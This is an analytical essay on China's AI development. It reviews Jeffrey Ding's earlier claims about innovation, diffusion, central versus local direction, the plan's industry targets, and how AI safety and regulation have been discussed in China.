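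Ding also argued that Chinese labs followed rather than led because they had to meet commercial targets. OpenAI and DeepMind could spend freely on uncertain research, but the labs at Alibaba and Tencent invested in an approach only after someone else had shown that it worked. He and his colleagues had reviewed 26 Chinese language models from 2020 to 2022 and found nothing like InstructGPT, the OpenAI method that used human feedback to make GPT-3's successors more useful.

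This still fits the record at the frontier, where American labs have reached each new level first. It fits DeepSeek less well, because the lab grew out of a hedge fund's side project and so did not face the same targets. R1 also achieved its results with so little computing that they are hard to explain as mere imitation. The older claim that China lacked fundamental innovation is too strong for 2026, though Chinese labs are still better at catching up than at taking the lead.

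Ding's warning about hype has held up better. He recalled the excitement over Wu Dao 2.0, a Chinese model that people soon forgot. Its makers published no paper and gave the public no access. The reaction to Kimi K3 was similar at first, but Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights within two weeks, which would let anyone check its abilities.

### Why the later indices do not show a trend

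China's score was 0.53 of the American score in Ding's index, 0.73 in the Center for Data Innovation's 2019 index (32.3 against 44.2) and 0.87 in Li and Yin's 2025 *Quantifying the AI Gap* (59.4 against 68.1). These ratios come from different scales, so the increase doesn't establish that China made steady progress relative to the United States.

Ding measured shares of the world total, while the Center for Data Innovation divided 100 points among only China, the United States and the European Union. This difference can change the result even when the underlying data stay the same. Recalculating Ding's eight proxies as shares of the combined Chinese and American total gives China 39 and the United States 61, which raises the ratio of China's score to the US score from 0.53 to 0.64.

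Li and Yin scored each country between fixed upper and lower limits, so the ratio of China's score to the US score depends on where they set the lower limit. Lowering both scores by 20 points would leave the gap at 8.7 points but reduce the ratio from 0.87 to 0.82. Li and Yin's seven categories also include policy and social impact, which Ding left out.

Two editions of the same index make a better comparison. In the Center for Data Innovation's 2021 update, China had 32.0 points and the United States 44.6, almost the same as in 2019. China gained ground on more than half of the updated measures, but the United States did very well on heavily weighted ones such as venture capital. The update used new data for only about half of the measures and kept the old values for the rest, so the scores were unlikely to change much.

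### Ding's argument for diffusion

Ding's later emphasis on diffusion counts against most of the figures above. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding explained that diffusion matters especially for general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses across the economy and depend on further innovations in the industries that adopt them. His historical example is the United States, which he says overtook Britain and Germany between 1870 and 1914 by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through almost every branch of manufacturing, not by leading in the era's most important inventions.

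He then argued that China is much weaker at diffusion than at innovation:

- China ranked 83rd in the world on an index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places below the United States.
- Fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized companies had begun using data-based predictions to improve their operations, according to a 2020 report.
- About 100 Chinese universities had at least one researcher who had published at a top AI conference, compared with about 400 American ones. Ding used this as a rough measure of where ordinary AI engineers could train.
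- American companies and universities wrote more than twice as many AI papers together as Chinese ones did between 2015 and 2019.

Mobile payments seem to contradict Ding, since they spread faster in China than almost anywhere else. He replied that they had no established credit card system to displace and that shops needed few skilled staff to use them. Industrial robots and cloud computing need engineers and experience with earlier technology, and he expected AI to spread more like them.

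His evidence has two weaknesses. Most of it predates capable language models, which companies can start using with far less equipment than robots require. The Center for Data Innovation, using different measures, also put China ahead of the United States in AI adoption in 2019.

A more basic objection is that diffusion may well decide which economy grows faster over several decades, but the lag between the two countries' best models matters more for some other purposes. A government that wants to find weaknesses in another country's computer networks, for example, needs a few very good models and people who can use them, whether or not its factories have adopted AI. A high rate of adoption cannot make up for a lag in the models used for that work.

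Recent evidence on AI use in China is mixed. According to Huxiu, ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had 155 million weekly users by mid-2026, about a ninth of the population. That is more consumer use than Ding foresaw in 2023, when he expected censorship to steer Chinese companies away from public chatbots and towards business software. Business use is less certain. Huxiu judged that Chinese models still lost track of long tasks and made too many errors with software tools, and that companies around the world would need another two to four years to adopt them reliably. Doubao's popularity doesn't show whether Ding's argument is right, because a chatbot, like a payment app, is the kind of consumer product he thought China could spread quickly. Testing his argument would require surveying Chinese and American companies with the same questions about how they use AI in their work.

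## Who directs China's AI development, and is safety discussed there?

China's central government sets the priorities for Chinese AI and closely controls some parts of it, especially chips, but local governments and private companies decide most of what gets built. This was roughly Ding's view in 2018, and most later evidence supports it, although the central government has increased its control since about 2022. Ding was also right that people in China were discussing AI safety, but he had only a few examples, and the discussion of long-term dangers was limited.

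### A familiar kind of plan

Ding found that AI was already a government priority before the 2017 plan. A 2016 State Council document on strategic industries put AI sixth in a list of 69 major tasks. That year, four central agencies also issued a three-year plan for AI and "Internet Plus", a policy of spreading the internet through older industries. Tianjin's USD 5 billion fund also came before the 2017 plan, which shows that cities were acting without waiting for instructions.

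China had already used this method in its 2006 science plan, which came with an estimated RMB 500 billion and sixteen "megaprojects". AI became a megaproject in 2017. About 2,000 officials, researchers and business managers helped draft the 2006 plan, and they disagreed publicly. In 2004 a group of prominent Chinese scientists criticised the draft in a special issue of *Nature*, at a time when many of their colleagues resented officials' growing control over research.

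Ding's other precedent was biotechnology. The government began with a modest programme in the 1980s and later set up a national coordinating body and thirty key laboratories. Between 1986 and 2000, it spent about RMB 1.5 billion through its main science fund. But decades of state priority did not make China a leader in fundamental research. From 2007 to 2015, it discovered 2.5 percent of the world's new drug molecules, compared with 56.3 percent for the United States.

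Ding did not expect AI to follow the same course, because far more kinds of organisation use it and private companies have much more influence. The Chinese genomics company BGI raised USD 81 million when it went public, about a three-hundredth of what Alibaba had raised in its own listing.

### The science ministry and the industry ministry

The 2016 Internet Plus plan made four agencies responsible for the AI industry: the science ministry, the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning. A year later, the State Council called for an office under the science ministry to carry out its new plan and left out the other three agencies. Ding cited a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations who thought the science ministry was asserting its claim to high technology.

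The other agencies soon became involved again. When the office opened in November 2017, 15 agencies were involved, and the announcement named the planning commission alongside the science ministry. In December, the industry ministry issued its own three-year action plan after consulting 30 leading companies about the indicators. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), this plan gave more immediate guidance and some concrete measures of progress up to 2020.

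Ding's evidence shows overlapping responsibilities more clearly than conflict. The same documents could also reflect a division of labour. *China's Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, a report from the US National Intelligence University, says the science ministry coordinates strategy and academic research, while the industry ministry coordinates the testing and use of applications. The science ministry's lead may also have a simpler explanation. According to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, China's leader Xi Jinping first gave oversight of the plan to Liu Yandong, who was responsible for science but had little background in technology, so she relied on the science agencies for the details.

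### Ding's own evidence for central control

Ding also described several ways in which the state could direct companies.

- **Government guidance funds**, which local governments and state-owned companies set up to finance favoured industries, had put more than USD 1 billion into Chinese startups. Their fundraising target for 2016 was RMB 3.3 trillion, while private funds raised RMB 2.2 trillion.
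- **The "national team"** consisted of four companies that the science ministry chose in November 2017 to lead national AI platforms: Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlyTek for voice.
- **Communist Party committees**, which check that a company is following the party's objectives, had appeared in more than 35 technology companies, including Baidu.
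- **"Special management shares"** were still a proposal. Internet regulators would take stakes of about 1 percent in large companies, with a seat on the board and the right to monitor content.

Ding wrote that the 2017 plan's directives "strongly guide" universities and private companies, and he called the Chinese approach "whole-of-society". Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, therefore lists him among writers who describe a unified national effort but also cites him repeatedly against that idea, and both uses are fair.

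Some of these tools are weaker evidence for the top-down reading than others. Many of the guidance funds belong to local governments, which have their own reasons for investing, and none of the 911 funds had yet successfully exited an investment. The companies on the national team already led their fields, and MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018) called the title "more a reflection of existing realities than a new impetus". Party committees and special shares are stronger evidence, but they are better suited to blocking a company's actions than to directing what its engineers invent.

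One principle of the 2017 plan is to use the socialist system's ability to concentrate resources on big tasks, but the next gives companies the main role in choosing technical approaches and setting product standards.

### How the two readings have fared

MacroPolo contrasted China's AI plan with its high-speed railways, which central officials designed and state-owned companies largely built. For AI, the State Council listed hundreds of desirable technologies and left local officials to pick those that might win them promotion. One development zone in Nanjing put RMB 8 billion into an AI venture fund. MacroPolo expected a lot of waste, and named AI chips and military projects as the main exceptions, where Beijing gave much more specific orders.

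Zeng's figures give the best support for Ding. Fourteen provinces had announced 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016, and many of the plans they issued after July 2017 were relabelled old ones. Eleven provinces also set 2020 targets for their core AI industries, which totalled RMB 344 billion, more than twice the national target of RMB 150 billion. Shanghai's and Sichuan's targets alone were enough to meet the national one. If the central government had been dividing the work among the provinces, their targets would not have exceeded its own by so much.

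Zeng went further and argued that the national plan was essentially an upgrade of local initiatives. That is harder to establish, because the order of events does not show what caused them, and the national plan clearly had effects of its own. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, counted more than 500 local policies with AI in the title between 2017 and May 2023. They also searched central documents, and provincial ones that cited the 2017 plan, for terms such as "national security" and "defence", and found that the provinces put their own economies first and did not share Beijing's security aims. This may be because provincial governments have no role in military work, but it is still evidence against the idea that everyone was pursuing one strategy.

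Bartley (2025) makes the best argument that Ding's account is out of date, in *China's AI Development Trajectory*. He accepts that decentralisation worked while Chinese companies could buy what they needed abroad. Once the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, local subsidies could not make up for the loss, and from 2022 Beijing took more control of coordination. Bartley calls the result a hybrid, in which markets and local governments still shape ordinary commercial uses while the party directs whatever it considers strategically vital.

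This seems right, though some of Bartley's evidence counts against it. In July 2025 Xi criticised local governments for "reckless investment" in strategic industries. He would not have needed to if they had been following central orders. The problem persisted, and the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 contains measures to stop local officials wasting money on ill-considered data centres, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. Central control has not always worked either. The government wanted China to meet 70 percent of its own semiconductor needs by 2025, but Bartley cites estimates that it met 30 percent in 2024.

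Ding saw two ways to read the government's 2023 reorganisation of the science ministry. The ministry gained a higher position in guiding science policy, which suggested centralisation. But it stopped managing large research grants, which could give scientists more say, as critics of the 2006 plan had wanted.

The state did not pick DeepSeek, the company that did most to change foreign opinions of Chinese AI. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and did not yet exist in 2017, when the science ministry chose the national team.

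"AI Plus", China's policy for spreading AI through the economy, looks much like the 2017 plan. The government announced AI Plus in 2024 and published the full directive in August 2025. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* found that it covered "pretty much everything", and ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* calls it a high-level roadmap for ministries to implement. Carnegie Endowment (2025) likened the approach to China's internet boom of the 2010s, when private investors backed companies on the coast, state funds spread money inland, and cities competed to become technology centres. Provinces have again adapted national policy to local interests. Ningxia's plans, for example, include datasets for its wine industry.

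The Jamestown Foundation (2025) reads the same directive as part of an increasingly centralised system, with artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) as a top priority. Provincial leaders' public statements fit this reading. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* reported that officials in several provinces publicly declared their support for Xi's instructions after a Politburo study session on AI. But as Zeng warns, such declarations are often a performance, and they are weak evidence of how a province will spend its money.

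Export controls let Beijing block some of what companies take abroad without deciding what they develop. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China began requiring a licence to export content-recommendation algorithms and several other AI technologies. Even so, DeepSeek and Alibaba have since released the weights of some of their best models for anyone in the world to download.

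### Did China meet the plan's targets?

Ding calculated a tenfold increase in the core AI industry by 2020, starting from an estimate by the research firm iiMedia. This would have required the industry to grow by about 115 percent a year.

China's core AI industry grew quickly, but probably not quickly enough to reach the 2020 target of RMB 150 billion. A vice minister put its size at RMB 51 billion at the end of 2019, according to Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). That is 3.4 times Ding's starting figure, or growth of about 84 percent a year. The two figures are probably comparable, because iiMedia Research, the firm behind Ding's estimate, also gives RMB 51 billion for 2019 in a later report, *2020年中国新基建时代人工智能产业发展报告*. The industry would have had to almost triple in 2020 to reach the target. Forecasts for that year ranged from RMB 40 billion to RMB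 160 billion, and Zeng found that most were far below RMB 150 billion.

The picture for 2025 is completely different.

| Year | Size of the core AI industry (RMB) | The plan's target (RMB) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 15 billion (estimate) | – |
| 2019 | 51 billion | – |
| 2020 | 40 to 160 billion (forecasts) | over 150 billion |
| 2024 | about 700 billion (implied by Beijing's share) | – |
| 2025 | over 1.2 trillion | over 400 billion |
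| 2030 | – | over 1 trillion |

The 2025 figure comes from the industry minister, as reported in Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). It is three times the 2025 target and already above the 2030 target. The 2024 figure is derived from Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025), which put the city's core AI industries at nearly RMB 350 billion, or half the national total.

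Part of this increase is real, but part probably comes from counting more things as "core". In August 2026 a research institute under the same ministry also gave a figure of over RMB 1.2 trillion for 2025, but for the AI industry as a whole. Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) reported that applications made up 55 percent of the industry chain. On Ding's reading of the plan, many of those applications belong under "AI-related" industries. If the 55 percent refers to value, removing all applications leaves about RMB 540 billion, still above the 2025 target but only about half the 2030 one. The institute's 40 percent growth rate also implies about RMB 860 billion for 2024, well above the RMB 700 billion implied by Beijing's figure.

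The definition of AI was loose from the start. The 2016 Internet Plus plan aimed for an AI market of hundreds of billions of renminbi by 2018, but the State Council's target for 2020 was only RMB 150 billion, so the two plans were probably using different definitions. Companies and local governments also had reasons to exaggerate. Zeng cites a Deloitte report's claim that "90% or even 99%" of China's AI companies were not really AI companies, and that some used the label to get subsidies. Those percentages are hard to believe, but companies clearly had an incentive to use the label.

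China therefore probably missed the 2020 target and met the 2025 one. Neither result is much evidence of who directs Chinese AI, because an industry can reach a target for reasons unrelated to the plan.

### What Ding found on safety in 2018

Some of Ding's evidence supported the belief that people in China hardly discussed AI safety. More than 150 people attended the 2017 Asilomar conference in California, which produced a well-known list of principles for developing AI safely. Only one of them, Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, worked at a Chinese institution. The Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit behind the conference, had funded 37 researchers to work on AI safety, none of them in China. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed its open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, three were at Chinese institutions, all at the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

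These numbers measure how many people in China took part in one American organisation's projects. Ding concluded only that China had little engagement with Western institutions on safety, and the numbers support no broader conclusion.

Ding relied mainly on the Tencent book for his account of discussion inside China. One chapter examined the Asilomar principles in detail and called for "controlling spells" on AI, probably an allusion to the spell that restrains the Monkey King in a classic Chinese novel. At a seminar to launch the book in November 2017, the dean of Tsinghua University's law school said that people should embrace AI rather than worry too much about it, while the head of a Beijing legal institute wanted scholars to deal with its legal problems in advance. Their disagreement was mostly about law. The book also served a national aim, since it presented leadership on AI ethics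 as a way for China to take the "strategic high ground".

Ding later found better examples of AI safety discussion in China. In an April 2019 article for the news site TechNode, he pointed to a long essay by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang on near-term and long-term AI safety. He also cited Zhou Zhihua, who leads a prominent AI laboratory at Nanjing University and had argued that researchers should stay away from "strong AI", roughly what others call AGI, even if it is possible.

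By 2023 Ding and his colleagues had looked at about 20 Chinese language models and found that the developers of around half had written a section on ethics, governance or safety. Most of these sections dealt with bias and toxic content rather than AGI. Ding thought Western organisations had inspired much of the concern about bias, but that worries about privacy and intrusive algorithms came from the Chinese public, especially after a journalistic investigation into how delivery companies' algorithms set drivers' deadlines. He said discussion of AGI and long-term safety in China was "not as robust and deep" as in the West.

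### Rules and research since then

By 2025, the State Council aimed to have initial AI laws and regulations, ethical norms, and an early ability to assess and control AI's risks. It gave no further details, which made these goals easy to meet.

China has met the first two at that basic level. An expert committee under the science ministry published a code of AI ethics in 2021. Binding rules for recommendation algorithms followed in 2022, and binding rules for synthetic media and public chatbots in 2023. Sheehan (2023) judged in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that Beijing was leading the way in AI regulation. China still had no general AI law at the end of 2025, but the plan did not require one by then.

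The third goal is harder to judge, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The 2023 rules require a security assessment for chatbots that could influence public opinion, and much of it involves checking that they do not produce politically forbidden content. The assessment gives the government real power over companies, but a model could pass it and still be dangerous in the ways that worried the people at Asilomar.

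China now has an institution for work on AI safety, the China AI Safety and Development Association. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call its creation a pivotal moment for the country's governance of advanced AI, though they expect it to face substantial challenges at home. In 2018, by contrast, Ding had to rely on a book chapter and a seminar for evidence that safety was being discussed in China.

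It is unclear how much influence its members will have. Singer and Sheehan (2025) found in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese policy has moved between control and growth since 2017, depending on how the economy is doing and how far behind China's leaders believe they are. If that pattern continues, safety rules will be most at risk when China seems to be falling behind. If the Jamestown Foundation is right, the party has made a top priority of AGI research, which Zhou wanted his colleagues to leave alone.

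The Tencent authors hoped that China would lead on AI ethics. Leading on AI ethics is now official policy, though in a form they may not have intended. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a broad Chinese effort to rewrite the global rules for AI around state control, helped by the US withdrawal from international talks on AI norms.
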